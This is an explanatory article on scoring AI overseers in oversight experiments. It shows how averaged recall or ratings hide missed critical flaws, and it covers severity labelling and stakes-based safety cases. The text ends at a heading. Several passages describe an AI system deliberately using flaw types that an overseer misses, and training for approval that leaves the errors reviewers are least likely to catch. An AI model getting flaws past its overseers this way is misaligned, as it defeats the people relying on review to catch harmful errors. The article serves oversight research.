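# Scoring AI overseers so that missed critical flaws count most

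## How an average score hides a missed critical flaw

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, an AI model or a team of both that checks an AI system's work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, medical advice or an experiment plan. To measure how good an overseer is, researchers run an oversight experiment. They give the overseer AI outputs whose flaws they already know or can establish, then compare the overseer's reports with those flaws.

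Interest in such experiments comes from the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor cannot always redo such a system's work to see whether it is right, so they have to rely on a method of checking and on earlier evidence that the method catches errors.

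That evidence is usually an average, such as the share of defects the overseer found or the mean grade on a rating scale. An average gives every defect or output the same weight, which matters little when all errors are about equally harmful. But if a few flaws would do more damage than all the others combined, an overseer can get a high average by catching the minor flaws while missing the dangerous ones.

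### Single answers and open-ended outputs

Early oversight experiments largely avoided the question of how much each error should count through their choice of task. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result at the end. For their first trial, the team left the experts out and used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key. They took 100 from a collection of school, university and professional exams, and another 100 about stories of some 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. Participants who could question a chat model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided results by up to 36 points.

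An average accuracy score can hide where overseers fail. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 multiple-choice questions for which human judgment was most needed. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 that the AI had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Overseers are needed most on those 76, but a single accuracy figure for all 122 would combine the two groups. Accuracy is still a reasonable score for a test like this, because the answer key shows only whether an answer is right or wrong, not how much a wrong answer would matter.

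Open-ended outputs are also harder to score because one output can contain several errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observed in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight had mostly asked whether judges reach the correct verdict on a solution. Far fewer had asked whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. Their datasets contain long solutions and arguments in which experts marked the errors. One part is a set of 20 AI-written arguments about contract law, half of which defend the wrong answer. Lawyers reviewed all 268 sentences, and at least two out of three reviewers objected to 104 of them, or about five per argument. A right-or-wrong score gives the same credit to an overseer who rejects such an argument after spotting all five flaws, one who spots only one, and one who rejects it for an invalid reason.

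The flaws in one output also differ in how much harm they would do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, gives the example of a program that was supposed to open files from one safe directory only. The AI-written code checked whether a file's path began with the name of that directory, so a user could get round the check with a similarly named directory. Suppose the same program also had a misspelt comment. A reviewer who reports only the misspelling and one who reports only the faulty path check have each found one of the two defects.

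A serious flaw can also take up very little text. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had an AI model insert one methodological flaw into each, such as an overlap between training data and test data. The typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about twenty words. AI models then had to choose the sounder of the two versions. When they chose wrongly, one recurring error was to criticise both plans without recognising which problem was decisive for the conclusion.

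Choosing between two versions is also easier than an overseer's usual task. When Ebadian and colleagues asked the models to rate each plan on its own from 0 to 100, every model's accuracy fell, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, rated the original above the flawed version in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers consider even these lower figures optimistic, because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and no clean copy to compare it with.

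### What an oversight experiment counts

A reference defect is a flaw that the experimenters know is in an output and use to check the overseer's findings. If they inserted it on purpose, it is a planted defect. A miss is a reference defect that the overseer does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a defect that is not real.

Experimenters need reference defects because they cannot rely on overseers to know what they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning that the program passed the automatic checks and participants could discover the problem only by reading the code closely, thinking through the requirements or running a well-aimed test. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 remaining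 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A study that relied on the participants' own assessments would have recorded most of these failures as successes.

From the counts of hits, misses and false alarms come the two standard scores, which *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, defines in the usual way. Recall is the share of real issues that the reviewer found. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match real issues. In the terms used here:

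recall = reference defects found ÷ all reference defects

precision = real defects reported ÷ all defects reported

An overseer can increase its recall by reporting everything that looks even faintly suspicious, but many of those reports will be false alarms. If it reports only the flaws it is certain of, its precision rises but it misses many others. Researchers therefore consider recall and precision together, often using their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

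None of these formulas includes severity, the harm a defect would do if it went uncorrected. Three levels are enough here: minor, major and critical. Some levels are much more common than others. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of defects from real code reviews, uses a finer scale. Its two lowest grades, which cover matters like misspellings and faults with an easy workaround, make up 46.8% of the defects. Defects that cause crashes or data loss are less common. Plain recall gives every defect equal weight, so the common grades largely determine the score.

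### Two invented overseers

The following example is invented. A test consists of 100 AI outputs that together contain 300 reference defects: 200 minor, 90 major and 10 critical. Each critical defect is in a different output. Overseers A and B both check all 100 outputs. A raises 30 false alarms and B raises 150. Neither misses more than one defect in any output.

| Severity | Reference defects | A finds | A misses | B finds | B misses |
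|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 200 | 180 | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| Major | 90 | 80 | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Critical | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| All | 300 | 262 | 38 | 204 | 96 |

A finds 262 of the 300 defects, a recall of 87.3%. B finds 204, a recall of 68.0%. A also raises 30 false alarms, so 262 of its 292 reports are real, a precision of 89.7%. B raises 150 false alarms, so 204 of its 354 reports are real, a precision of 57.6%. The F1 scores are 88.5% for A and 62.4% for B.

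A missed eight of the ten critical defects and B missed one, yet A seems better on these figures because it missed fewer defects overall and raised fewer false alarms. If the outputs go into use after the check, A's approval lets eight critical defects through.

A's recall is 19.3 percentage points higher than B's, a lead of 58 defects out of 300. A found 60 more minor defects than B, which add 20 points to its lead, and five more major defects, which add another 1.7. B found seven more critical defects than A, but these reduce the lead by only 2.3 points because each defect counts for one three-hundredth of the total, regardless of severity. An overseer who found every minor and major defect but no critical ones would have a recall of 96.7%, well above both A and B.

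Scoring each overseer by the share of outputs from which it removed every defect does not help either. No output contains two misses by the same overseer, so A's 38 misses leave 62 of the 100 outputs with nothing overlooked, while B's 96 misses leave only four. A would lead by an even wider margin than before.

Breaking recall down by severity shows a difference between A and B that pooling the three levels hides. A's recall is 90.0% for minor defects, 88.9% for major ones and 20.0% for critical ones. B's is 60.0%, 83.3% and 90.0%.

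B is not the better overseer in every setting. Its false alarms are a burden, and it misses 80 minor defects that somebody may have to fix later. McAleese and colleagues raised the same difficulty for single reviews when they asked whether a critique that reports one serious bug and makes one false claim is better than one that reports two minor quibbles. The answer depends on how much worse the serious bug is than a quibble, but unweighted recall and precision count the two equally.

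### The same effect on a rating scale

Many experiments use grades instead of defect counts. Grades can reflect severity, because a rater can give a very low grade to an output with a critical flaw. But averaging the grades can hide that flaw, just as a defect count can.

Suppose raters grade the quality of 100 outputs from 1 to 7 after an overseer has checked them. The overseer misses a critical flaw in one output, which gets a 1, and the other 99 each get a 7. The mean is (99 × 7 + 1) ÷ 100 = 6.94, only 0.06 lower than it would have been without the flaw. If a second overseer missed a small blemish in each of seven outputs, and those got a 6 while the rest got a 7, the mean would be 6.93, slightly lower than the score of the overseer that missed the critical flaw.

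A difference of 0.06 is also easy to miss among the normal variation in human grades. If grades have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of 100 independent grades has a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the effect of the missed flaw. The scale also has a floor, so a program that fails on an unusual input and a program that deletes a customer's records may both receive a 1, although the second does far more harm.

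This assumes that the raters notice the flaw. If they miss it, as the overseer did, the output keeps its 7 and the mean does not change. McAleese and colleagues had raters grade code reviews on a scale from 1 to 7. They showed the raters a description of the known bug and found that raters agreed more closely when they had one.

A commercial code reviewer showed a similar gap between how useful its comments were rated and how many defects it found. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Code Assist on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. On average, three AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, including valid remarks on other matters, but credited it with finding only 8.1% of the known defects.

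## Deciding whether the worst misses should dominate the score

Whether an average is a good score for an oversight task depends on how many misses it takes to cause serious harm, and on whether anyone can find and repair a miss before that harm occurs. An average suits an overseer of customer-service replies, because if it lets a wrong delivery date through, the customer complains and the company corrects it. It is a poor score for an overseer that might approve a command erasing the only copy of a database, because a single miss would do serious harm that nobody could repair.

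Before choosing a score, experimenters can take the worst defect that the overseer could plausibly miss and ask what would happen if it got through once. The score should measure average performance if later work could make up for the miss, but critical misses should largely determine it if a single one could do irreversible harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a version of this test that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The system's average behaviour over a long period is what matters, and developers can keep collecting its mistakes and retraining it during that time. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can cause severe harm before developers retrain the system.

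The formal version compares the system with an ideal one that always acts as intended. Let ρ be the most value that a single bad decision can lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss can grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

If ρ is 1 and k is 100, and we ignore the formula's unspecified constant factor, the limit on the total loss after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is one million, or 0.01 per decision. The system still makes mistakes whenever its tasks change, but retraining corrects them and the average loss shrinks.

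This limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy the whole project, ρ is as large as the project's value, and the limit does not rule out losing all of it on the first day.

The formula also applies only if the training signal catches every mistake. When it misses some, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρ × ε × T, where ε is the share of decisions that remain wrong after training. With ρ at 1 and ε at 0.001, this term is 1,000 after a million decisions and 100,000 after 100 million. This loss per decision does not fall with more decisions, because retraining cannot fix misses that nobody finds.

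### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides which is right. Their safety case is for a system that does AI research in an offline data centre. The system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

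The argument has to show that the system makes errors in at most a small share of cases, and that so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. To show the second, the researchers estimate how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research and compare that with how many the system could take in one period. Suppose, for illustration, that the system takes 500 actions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance of sabotage is below one in a billion. If it takes only one, the chance is 39% at the same error rate.

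Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, rather than assuming that errors are independent or of average harm. They do this because they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting errors would do. They argue that the setting is safe even under this assumption, but accept that the argument works only where stakes are low, which is probably not the case for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors, posting as Marie_DB, called the low-stakes claim the sketch's weakest part.

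The researchers hope that in high-stakes settings people make fewer errors when the flaw is more severe, so that the remaining errors would be inconsequential. They consider this plausible but offer no evidence for it. An oversight experiment can test it by reporting misses at each level of severity. Overseer A in the invented example has the opposite pattern, with a recall of 90% for minor defects and 20% for critical ones.

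Whether a setting is low-stakes also depends on how safely people can learn about mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer can test a trading system with virtual money, then with real money, and learn at each step from losses it can afford. Nobody can safely test whether a superhuman system is misaligned by releasing it and waiting to see if it causes a catastrophe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that an over-optimistic safety assessment based on AI-produced research could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

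### The expected-loss objection

Someone can accept all this and still deny that a special score is needed. An overseer's expected loss is the probability of each kind of miss multiplied by the harm it causes, summed over all kinds. That sum already accounts for a rare catastrophe, provided that the experimenter enters the correct value for its harm.

The running example supports this. Suppose a missed minor defect adds 1 penalty point, a major one 10 and a critical one 1,000. A's misses then total 20 + 100 + 8,000 = 8,120 points, and B's total 80 + 150 + 1,000 = 1,230. Over 100 outputs, an ordinary average puts B far ahead, with 12.3 points per output against 81.2 for A.

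Scoring by something other than expected loss can favour the more harmful overseer. With the same weights, missing one critical defect adds 1,000 points of loss, and missing 300 major defects adds 3,000. A score based only on the worst miss would rank the overseer with the 300 major misses higher.

One reply to the objection is that many experiments cannot record the full harm of an error because their rating scales cap it. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores errors from 0 to 4. A wrong year for a major event gets 2.0 and an invented court case gets 4.0, so two wrong years count as much in an average as one invented case. This is a good reason to replace the scale, but it does not answer the objection, which assumes that harms are scored correctly.

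A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows the true cost of a critical miss. Suppose one overseer misses a single critical defect and another misses 50 major ones at 10 points each, for a total of 500. If a critical miss costs 100 points, the first overseer does less harm, but if it costs 10,000, the second does. An experimenter who gives the lower figure a 90% chance and the higher one 10% gets an expected cost of 1,090 points, which favours the second overseer. The calculation is valid, but 1,000 of those points come from the less likely figure, for which there may be little evidence. Reporting critical misses separately lets readers apply their own estimate.

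An irreversible loss raises a different problem because later successes cannot make up for it. Imagine a project that needs 1,000 AI outputs in a row, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a critical defect that the overseer misses and that ends the project. Everything after the first such miss is lost, so the project has a 37% chance of reaching the end, and the expected number of good outputs is about 632, rather than the 999 implied by an average success rate of 99.9%. The experimenter can account for this by calculating expected loss over the whole project, but not by assigning a fixed penalty to each defect, because a miss at the tenth output destroys far more than a miss at the 990th.

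Expected loss also requires a probability for each kind of flaw, which experimenters usually take from the mix of flaws in their test. An AI system trying to get flaws past its overseer can change that mix. Suppose there are ten kinds of critical flaw, and an overseer catches 99% of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overseer's recall is 90.1%. A system that knew about the weak spot could use only the tenth kind, and 90% of its flaws would get through. With partial knowledge, it would get fewer through, but still more than the 9.9% missed in the test.

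The AI system doesn't have to intend this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a system to win human approval has a similar effect, because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. A defender of expected loss can answer by computing it over the mix of flaws the system would actually produce. But if the system is a well-informed adversary, the expected loss becomes the loss in the overseer's weakest area, which is what a worst-case score measures.

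Finally, the average loss in a test can differ from the expected loss. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that average performance does not summarise what matters when losses have a long tail, meaning that a few rare losses are enormous. Navaie cites other work for this but does not demonstrate it. Suppose a miss that adds one million points of loss occurs once in 10,000 reviews, which adds 100 points per review to the expected loss. A test of 1,000 reviews cannot estimate that contribution accurately. It has a 90% chance of containing no such miss, in which case its average omits the 100 points. If it does contain one, the average rises by 1,000 points, ten times too much.

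The problem can be even worse if losses have no upper limit. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance or even an infinite mean, so averages converge very slowly or not at all. Changing the formula does not supply the missing data. For example, CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, would also leave out a catastrophe that never occurred in the test.

The objection is therefore right that the goal is to reduce expected harm. It is weaker as a defence of the averages that experimenters report, because those depend on capped or guessed harm values, the test's own mix of flaws, and a sample that may contain no catastrophes.

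### How severe the errors of AI models are

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how real errors vary in severity. Wang measured this for 21 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 questions in eight subject areas, including law, science and finance. Two AI judges scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a major fabrication. If they disagreed by more than one point, a third judge scored the answer and the median of the three scores was used. Three human raters also scored a sample of 519 answers.

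Errors became rarer as severity rose, and for 17 of the 21 models, a curve other than a simple exponential best described the decline. No model's errors followed a pure power law, the classic heavy-tailed pattern. Wang calls the results heavy-tailed only in the sense that severe errors become rare more slowly than an exponential curve would predict, and acknowledges that a scale ending at 4 cannot support a stronger claim. The study shows how often the models' answers received each severity label, but it does not show that the harm from AI errors is heavy-tailed.

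Wang's main claim is that models with equal error rates differ in how severe their errors are. Wang measures this with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. For each extra point of severity, the number of errors at or above that level falls by a factor of 10 to the power b, so a low b means severe errors are relatively common. Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes, based on what Wang calls human-consensus scores. The appendix cited for those scores contains only results from the AI judges, which gave 31 such pairs.

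The slope is also a doubtful guide to danger. Wang's leading example compares two models that both got 58.6% of questions wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B with a slope of 1.122. Given its lower slope, DeepSeek should produce a larger share of severe errors. But Wang's estimates of errors scoring 3.0 or higher are almost equal, at 4,261 per million questions for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. At 2.5 or higher, DeepSeek has fewer errors, with 11,028 against Ministral's 18,291. The two slopes describe different parts of the scale, because in the results for all 10,000 questions Wang fitted DeepSeek's slope from a severity of 0.5 upwards and Ministral's from 2.5.

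A direct count of severe errors is more convincing. Among pairs of models with similar error rates, 58 differed significantly in how often they made errors scoring 3.0 or higher. Llama-3.1-8B got 60.7% of questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B got 59.2% wrong, but they made 9,750 and 3,252 of these severe errors per million, respectively. The largest gap in the published estimates is about 3.5-fold, although Wang writes that models with matched accuracy can differ tenfold in their rates of severe errors.

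Even these differences need some caution, because the AI judges exaggerated severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only 22% of the judges' scores of 3.0 or higher. In a separate check of answers that the judges had scored 2.0, 15% to 55% of the scores were exaggerated, depending on the model. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from the judges.

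The study did not test overseers, but two of its other results are relevant to them. Severe errors were often of a different kind from mild ones. In the human-rated sample, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact and none were fabrications. Among errors scoring 2.0 to 4.0, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. An overseer that is good at spotting wrong dates may therefore not be good at spotting invented court cases. Each model's errors on the easiest questions were also a poor basis for predicting how many severe errors it would make on the hardest ones. Wang's predictions came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and were too low for 17.

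### What a rare miss means at scale

A miss too rare to notice in a test can happen many times in use. If an overseer lets a harmful defect through once in 10,000 reviews, a million reviews will contain about 100 such misses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by Anthropic researchers that severe behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may become consequential given how many queries deployed models receive. It also notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment become less precise for rarer events.

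The rate of harmful misses depends on how often critical defects occur and how often the overseer misses them. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a critical defect. B misses 10% of critical defects, or 100 per million outputs reviewed. A misses 80%, or 800 per million. A therefore misses 700 more critical defects per million outputs than B, even though A has the higher overall recall.

A test that finds no harmful misses is less reassuring than it seems. If the true rate is one harmful miss in 10,000 reviews, a test of 10,000 ordinary reviews has a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, an experimenter would need about 30,000 reviews with no harmful misses. Special sampling methods can reduce that number.

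Whether 100 misses in a million are acceptable depends on what each one does. A retailer may be able to tolerate 100 wrong refunds. But if a single miss could cause irreversible harm, a miss rate of one in 10,000 makes at least one such miss virtually certain over a million reviews, and even a rate of one in a million leaves a 63% chance. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie mentions this figure only as an analogy, because AI safety lacks the failure statistics needed to set a comparable target, but proposes requiring stricter evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse.

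### When a plain average is the better score

Many oversight tasks don't need a more complicated score. A plain average is enough if serious harm would take many misses and people reliably discover mistakes in time to correct them. Discovering mistakes matters as much as the size of each one, since a long series of small errors that nobody understands can do as much damage as one large error.

Plain recall is also preferable when defects differ little in severity, or when the overseers being compared miss the same mix of minor, major and critical defects. All the scores would then rank the overseers in the same order, but plain recall would be less noisy. For an overseer that finds 80% of defects, recall has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points when measured on 300 independent defects, compared with 12.6 points when measured on ten critical ones. Developers who compare many small changes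 to an overseer may need the more precise figure, provided that they check critical misses separately before deploying the overseer.

Unreliable severity labels are another reason to prefer a plain average. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five, the new ranking of the models by slope barely correlated with the old one (rank correlation 0.16). If a ranking changes that much with the choice of labels, weighting by severity adds error to the score.

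An average score can also be enough when an independent safeguard follows the review. If a company keeps backups that the AI system cannot reach, and the overseer misses a destructive command, the company may lose an afternoon's work instead of the whole database. The experimenter should judge each miss by the harm that remains after the safeguard has worked, and allow for the chance that the safeguard fails.

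## Defining severity levels and labelling defects

To score critical misses separately, experimenters need to know which defects are critical, and they should decide this before the test. They first define each severity level by what would happen if nobody corrected the defect, and write example defects, called anchors, to show what belongs at each level. Several raters then independently label the severity of every reference defect before anyone has seen an overseer's results. When the raters disagree, the experimenters apply a rule they fixed in advance.

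### Levels and anchor examples

The same defect can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A rounding error might move a line on a chart by one pixel, or it might change a patient's dose. The definitions therefore have to name the setting and the kinds of harm that count. For an invented program that manages a clinic's records, they might look like this:

| Level | If nobody corrects the defect | Anchor example |
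|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nobody comes to harm or loses work | A button has a misspelt label |
| Major | People lose time or money, but can undo the damage | Reminders give the wrong day, so patients miss appointments |
| Critical | Somebody suffers serious harm, or the damage is permanent | The program hides a patient's second drug allergy |

Anchors are most useful near the boundary between two severity levels. If the program deletes a day's appointments and the clinic can restore them from a backup, the defect is major, but if it deletes the only copy of the allergy records, the defect is critical. Some anchors should describe an omission, such as a necessary test left out of a treatment plan, because raters looking for wrong statements may overlook what is missing.

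Three severity levels are not always enough. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) put harmful recommendations into a clinician's notes to see whether AI models would repeat them. Independent clinicians sorted the recommendations into four levels based on World Health Organization definitions: mild, moderate, severe and death. The separate level for death keeps a fatal recommendation from counting the same as one that causes serious but survivable harm. The researchers published the recommendations with their labels, so readers who disagree with a label can change it and recalculate the results.

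Raters need both definitions and practice with the scale. Translation researchers often use the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, in which raters mark each error in a translation and give it a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) summarises the framework's guidelines, which recommend training and three raters per text. Experimenters can also give raters a calibration set, a few texts with known errors, to check that they apply the scale as intended.

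### Keeping likelihood and difficulty out of the label

A severity label should leave out how likely the harm is and how hard the defect is to spot, though raters can easily mix these into their judgments.

A program might erase a clinic's records when the disk fills up, which happens in one clinic in 100. A rater who thinks this is too unlikely to matter may label the defect major instead of critical. If an analyst then multiplies the harm by the 1% chance, the score discounts the defect twice. The chance also depends on the setting, since an attacker could fill the disk on purpose. If raters record the severity and the chance of harm in separate columns, the analyst can change the chance for a new setting and keep the severity label.

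Mixing difficulty into severity labels also distorts the result. Suppose raters in the running example had labelled as critical ten of the minor defects that Overseer B missed, because they were hard to spot. B would then have found nine of 20 critical defects, and its critical recall would fall from 90% to 45%, even though it missed no more dangerous defects than before. The silent faults that Dissanayake and colleagues studied were by definition hard to discover, but that alone doesn't make them severe.

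The opposite mistake is to give an obvious danger a low severity label because "somebody would notice". The experiment is supposed to measure whether the overseer notices. Experimenters can measure difficulty by showing the defects to a separate group of reviewers and recording how many find each one. They can then report critical recall separately for easy and hard defects.

### Errors that readers cannot notice

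*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) bases the severity of text recognition errors on whether people can notice them. Text recognition software turns an image of a page into text. Its accuracy is usually measured by the character error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to correct the text divided by the length of the correct text. This measure treats "strategicallv" for "strategically" as equal to "ACFD" for "AGFD", the initials of an agency. A reader will easily repair the first error but cannot tell that the second is an error.

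Nguyen and Zang had an AI judge rate each error on a five-level scale. Level 0 is a cosmetic change, level 1 an obvious error that the context lets readers repair, and level 2 a plausible alternative that they may notice. At level 3, readers can tell that something is wrong but cannot repair it. At level 4, the text reads perfectly and is false. The severity of an error is an average over the levels, based on the probability that the judge gives to each:

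severity = sum over levels k from 0 to 4 of (probability of level k × k/4)

If the judge gives level 3 a probability of 60% and level 4 a probability of 40%, the severity is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. The severity-weighted error rate is the sum of the severities divided by the length of the correct text. One line of 35 characters contained six errors, an unweighted error rate of 17.1%. Their severities added up to 1.90, so the weighted rate was 5.4%.

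Readers of English, Vietnamese or Chinese rated about 85 single errors per language on the same scale. By the readers' ratings, the 10% of errors that the judge rated worst contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that the readers rated worst. The judge and the readers agreed well on how hard an error is to notice and repair, but the readers were not rating the harm it would cause.

The researchers also asked readers to choose between transcriptions that the plain and weighted rates had ranked in opposite order. They compared the weighted rate with a normalised rate, which ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. English readers' choices matched the weighted rate in 71% of cases and the normalised rate in 58%. For Chinese the figures were 78% and 60%, but for Vietnamese the two rates did equally well. When readers rated whole transcriptions, the normalised rate matched their ratings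 at least as well as the weighted rate did. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend the weighted rate for finding and grading individual errors, not for scoring a whole transcription.

Severity here should include how easily the reader can detect an error, because the reader comes after the software and may repair its errors. People who use an AI output after an overseer has approved it may also repair its errors, but the severity label must not depend on how hard the defect is for the overseer to spot.

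Detectability alone is also not enough to set severity. A wrong name in a novel and a wrong dose in a prescription could both reach level 4 if they read naturally. Experimenters should first decide what harm the defect could do, then estimate how much of it later users would prevent.

The definition must also state whether visibility makes an error more or less severe. Freitag and colleagues defined a major translation error partly as one in a "visible or important part of the content", so visibility could make an error more severe. Nguyen and Zang treat an error as less severe if readers can see and repair it. Each choice suits its purpose, but a rater told only to "consider visibility" could apply either one.

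### NOHARM's nine-point scale

The medical benchmark NOHARM, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), follows much of this procedure. Its 100 cases are based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers collected possible actions, including tests, drugs and follow-up visits, from eight AI models. Some actions were appropriate and others were harmful. After the researchers merged duplicates and physicians checked the list, 4,249 actions remained in total.

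Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines an established method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. They considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. A rating above the middle means that a good answer should include the action, and a rating below it means that the answer should not. The distance from 5 gives the severity of getting it wrong:

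| Rating | Error | Harm tier |
|---:|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | None, because the action is uncertain | None |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

If all three physicians give an urgent blood test a 9, an answer that omits the test contains a severe error. The scale applies equally to harmful omissions and harmful recommendations. Because the labels are attached to actions rather than to a particular model's answers, researchers can reuse them for every new model.

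But the scale uses one number for both whether an action is right and how much it matters. A drug that might save or kill the patient could get a 5 because its benefits and risks balance, and it would then have no harm tier. For an overseer test, it is safer to ask raters separately whether something is a defect and how much harm it would do.

### What a unanimity rule costs

NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, its severity drops by one tier, for example from severe to moderate. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule because they consider judgements of severe harm inherently noisy. Severe errors count most in the benchmark's score.

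The rule removes doubtful severe labels, but it also downgrades some errors that really are severe. Take the ten critical and 90 major defects of the running example, and assume that each rater recognises a critical defect as critical 90% of the time and wrongly calls a major one critical 10% of the time. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

| A defect counts as critical if | Critical defects labelled correctly | Major defects labelled critical |
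|---|---:|---:|
| One rater, working alone, says so | 9.0 of 10 | 9.0 of 90 |
| At least two of three raters say so | 9.7 of 10 | 2.5 of 90 |
| All three raters say so | 7.3 of 10 | 0.1 of 90 |

With one rater, half of the critical labels are wrong, because major defects far outnumber critical ones and some are mislabelled as critical. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all of these false labels but loses more than a quarter of the real critical defects. A majority rule keeps almost all of the real ones, though about a fifth of its critical labels are false. If each rater recognises only 80% of critical defects, unanimity loses almost half of them. Unanimity also becomes stricter as raters are added. With five raters who each recognise 90% of critical defects, it would keep only 59% of them. Real raters often share the same training and make the same mistakes, so extra raters change the labels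 less than these figures suggest.

If one specialist in three does not recognise how dangerous a flaw is, an overseer may not either. Requiring unanimity could therefore leave mostly obvious dangers in the critical group and make overseers look better than they are. Experimenters can check this by calculating critical recall twice, once for defects that every rater called critical and once for those that at least one rater did.

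NOHARM's published agreement figures do not show how often its physicians agreed on severity. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count three ratings as concordant if all are within two points of one another. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9, which stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, therefore count as agreement. Wu and colleagues also cite a kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but it measures how well an AI grader and physicians agreed on whether an answer contained a given action, not on how harmful an error was.

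### Relabelling two defects in the running example

Two of ten defects could plausibly lose their critical label under NOHARM's rule. The effect on the critical miss rate, the share of critical defects that an overseer missed, depends on which two. In this version of the example, the one critical defect that B missed is among the eight that A missed, and raters relabel two of the ten as major.

| Defects relabelled as major | A's critical miss rate | B's critical miss rate |
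|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Two that only A missed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Two that both found | 8 of 8 (100%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| One that both missed and one that only A missed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |

Plain recall is the same in every row because the test still contains the same defects. B also keeps its lead on critical defects, since the gap between the two is large.

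Relabelling could easily change a closer comparison. Suppose a third overseer missed two of the ten critical defects, both of which B found. Its critical miss rate is 20% against B's 10%. If raters relabel those two defects as major, its rate falls to 0% and B's rises to 12.5%, so the third overseer looks better. Raters who already know the results could cause this reversal unintentionally, because people easily persuade themselves that a flaw their preferred overseer missed was not so serious. The labels therefore have to be final before the overseers' reports arrive. If somebody later finds a genuine labelling error, the experimenters should correct it and publish the scores under both sets of labels.

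### How far raters agree

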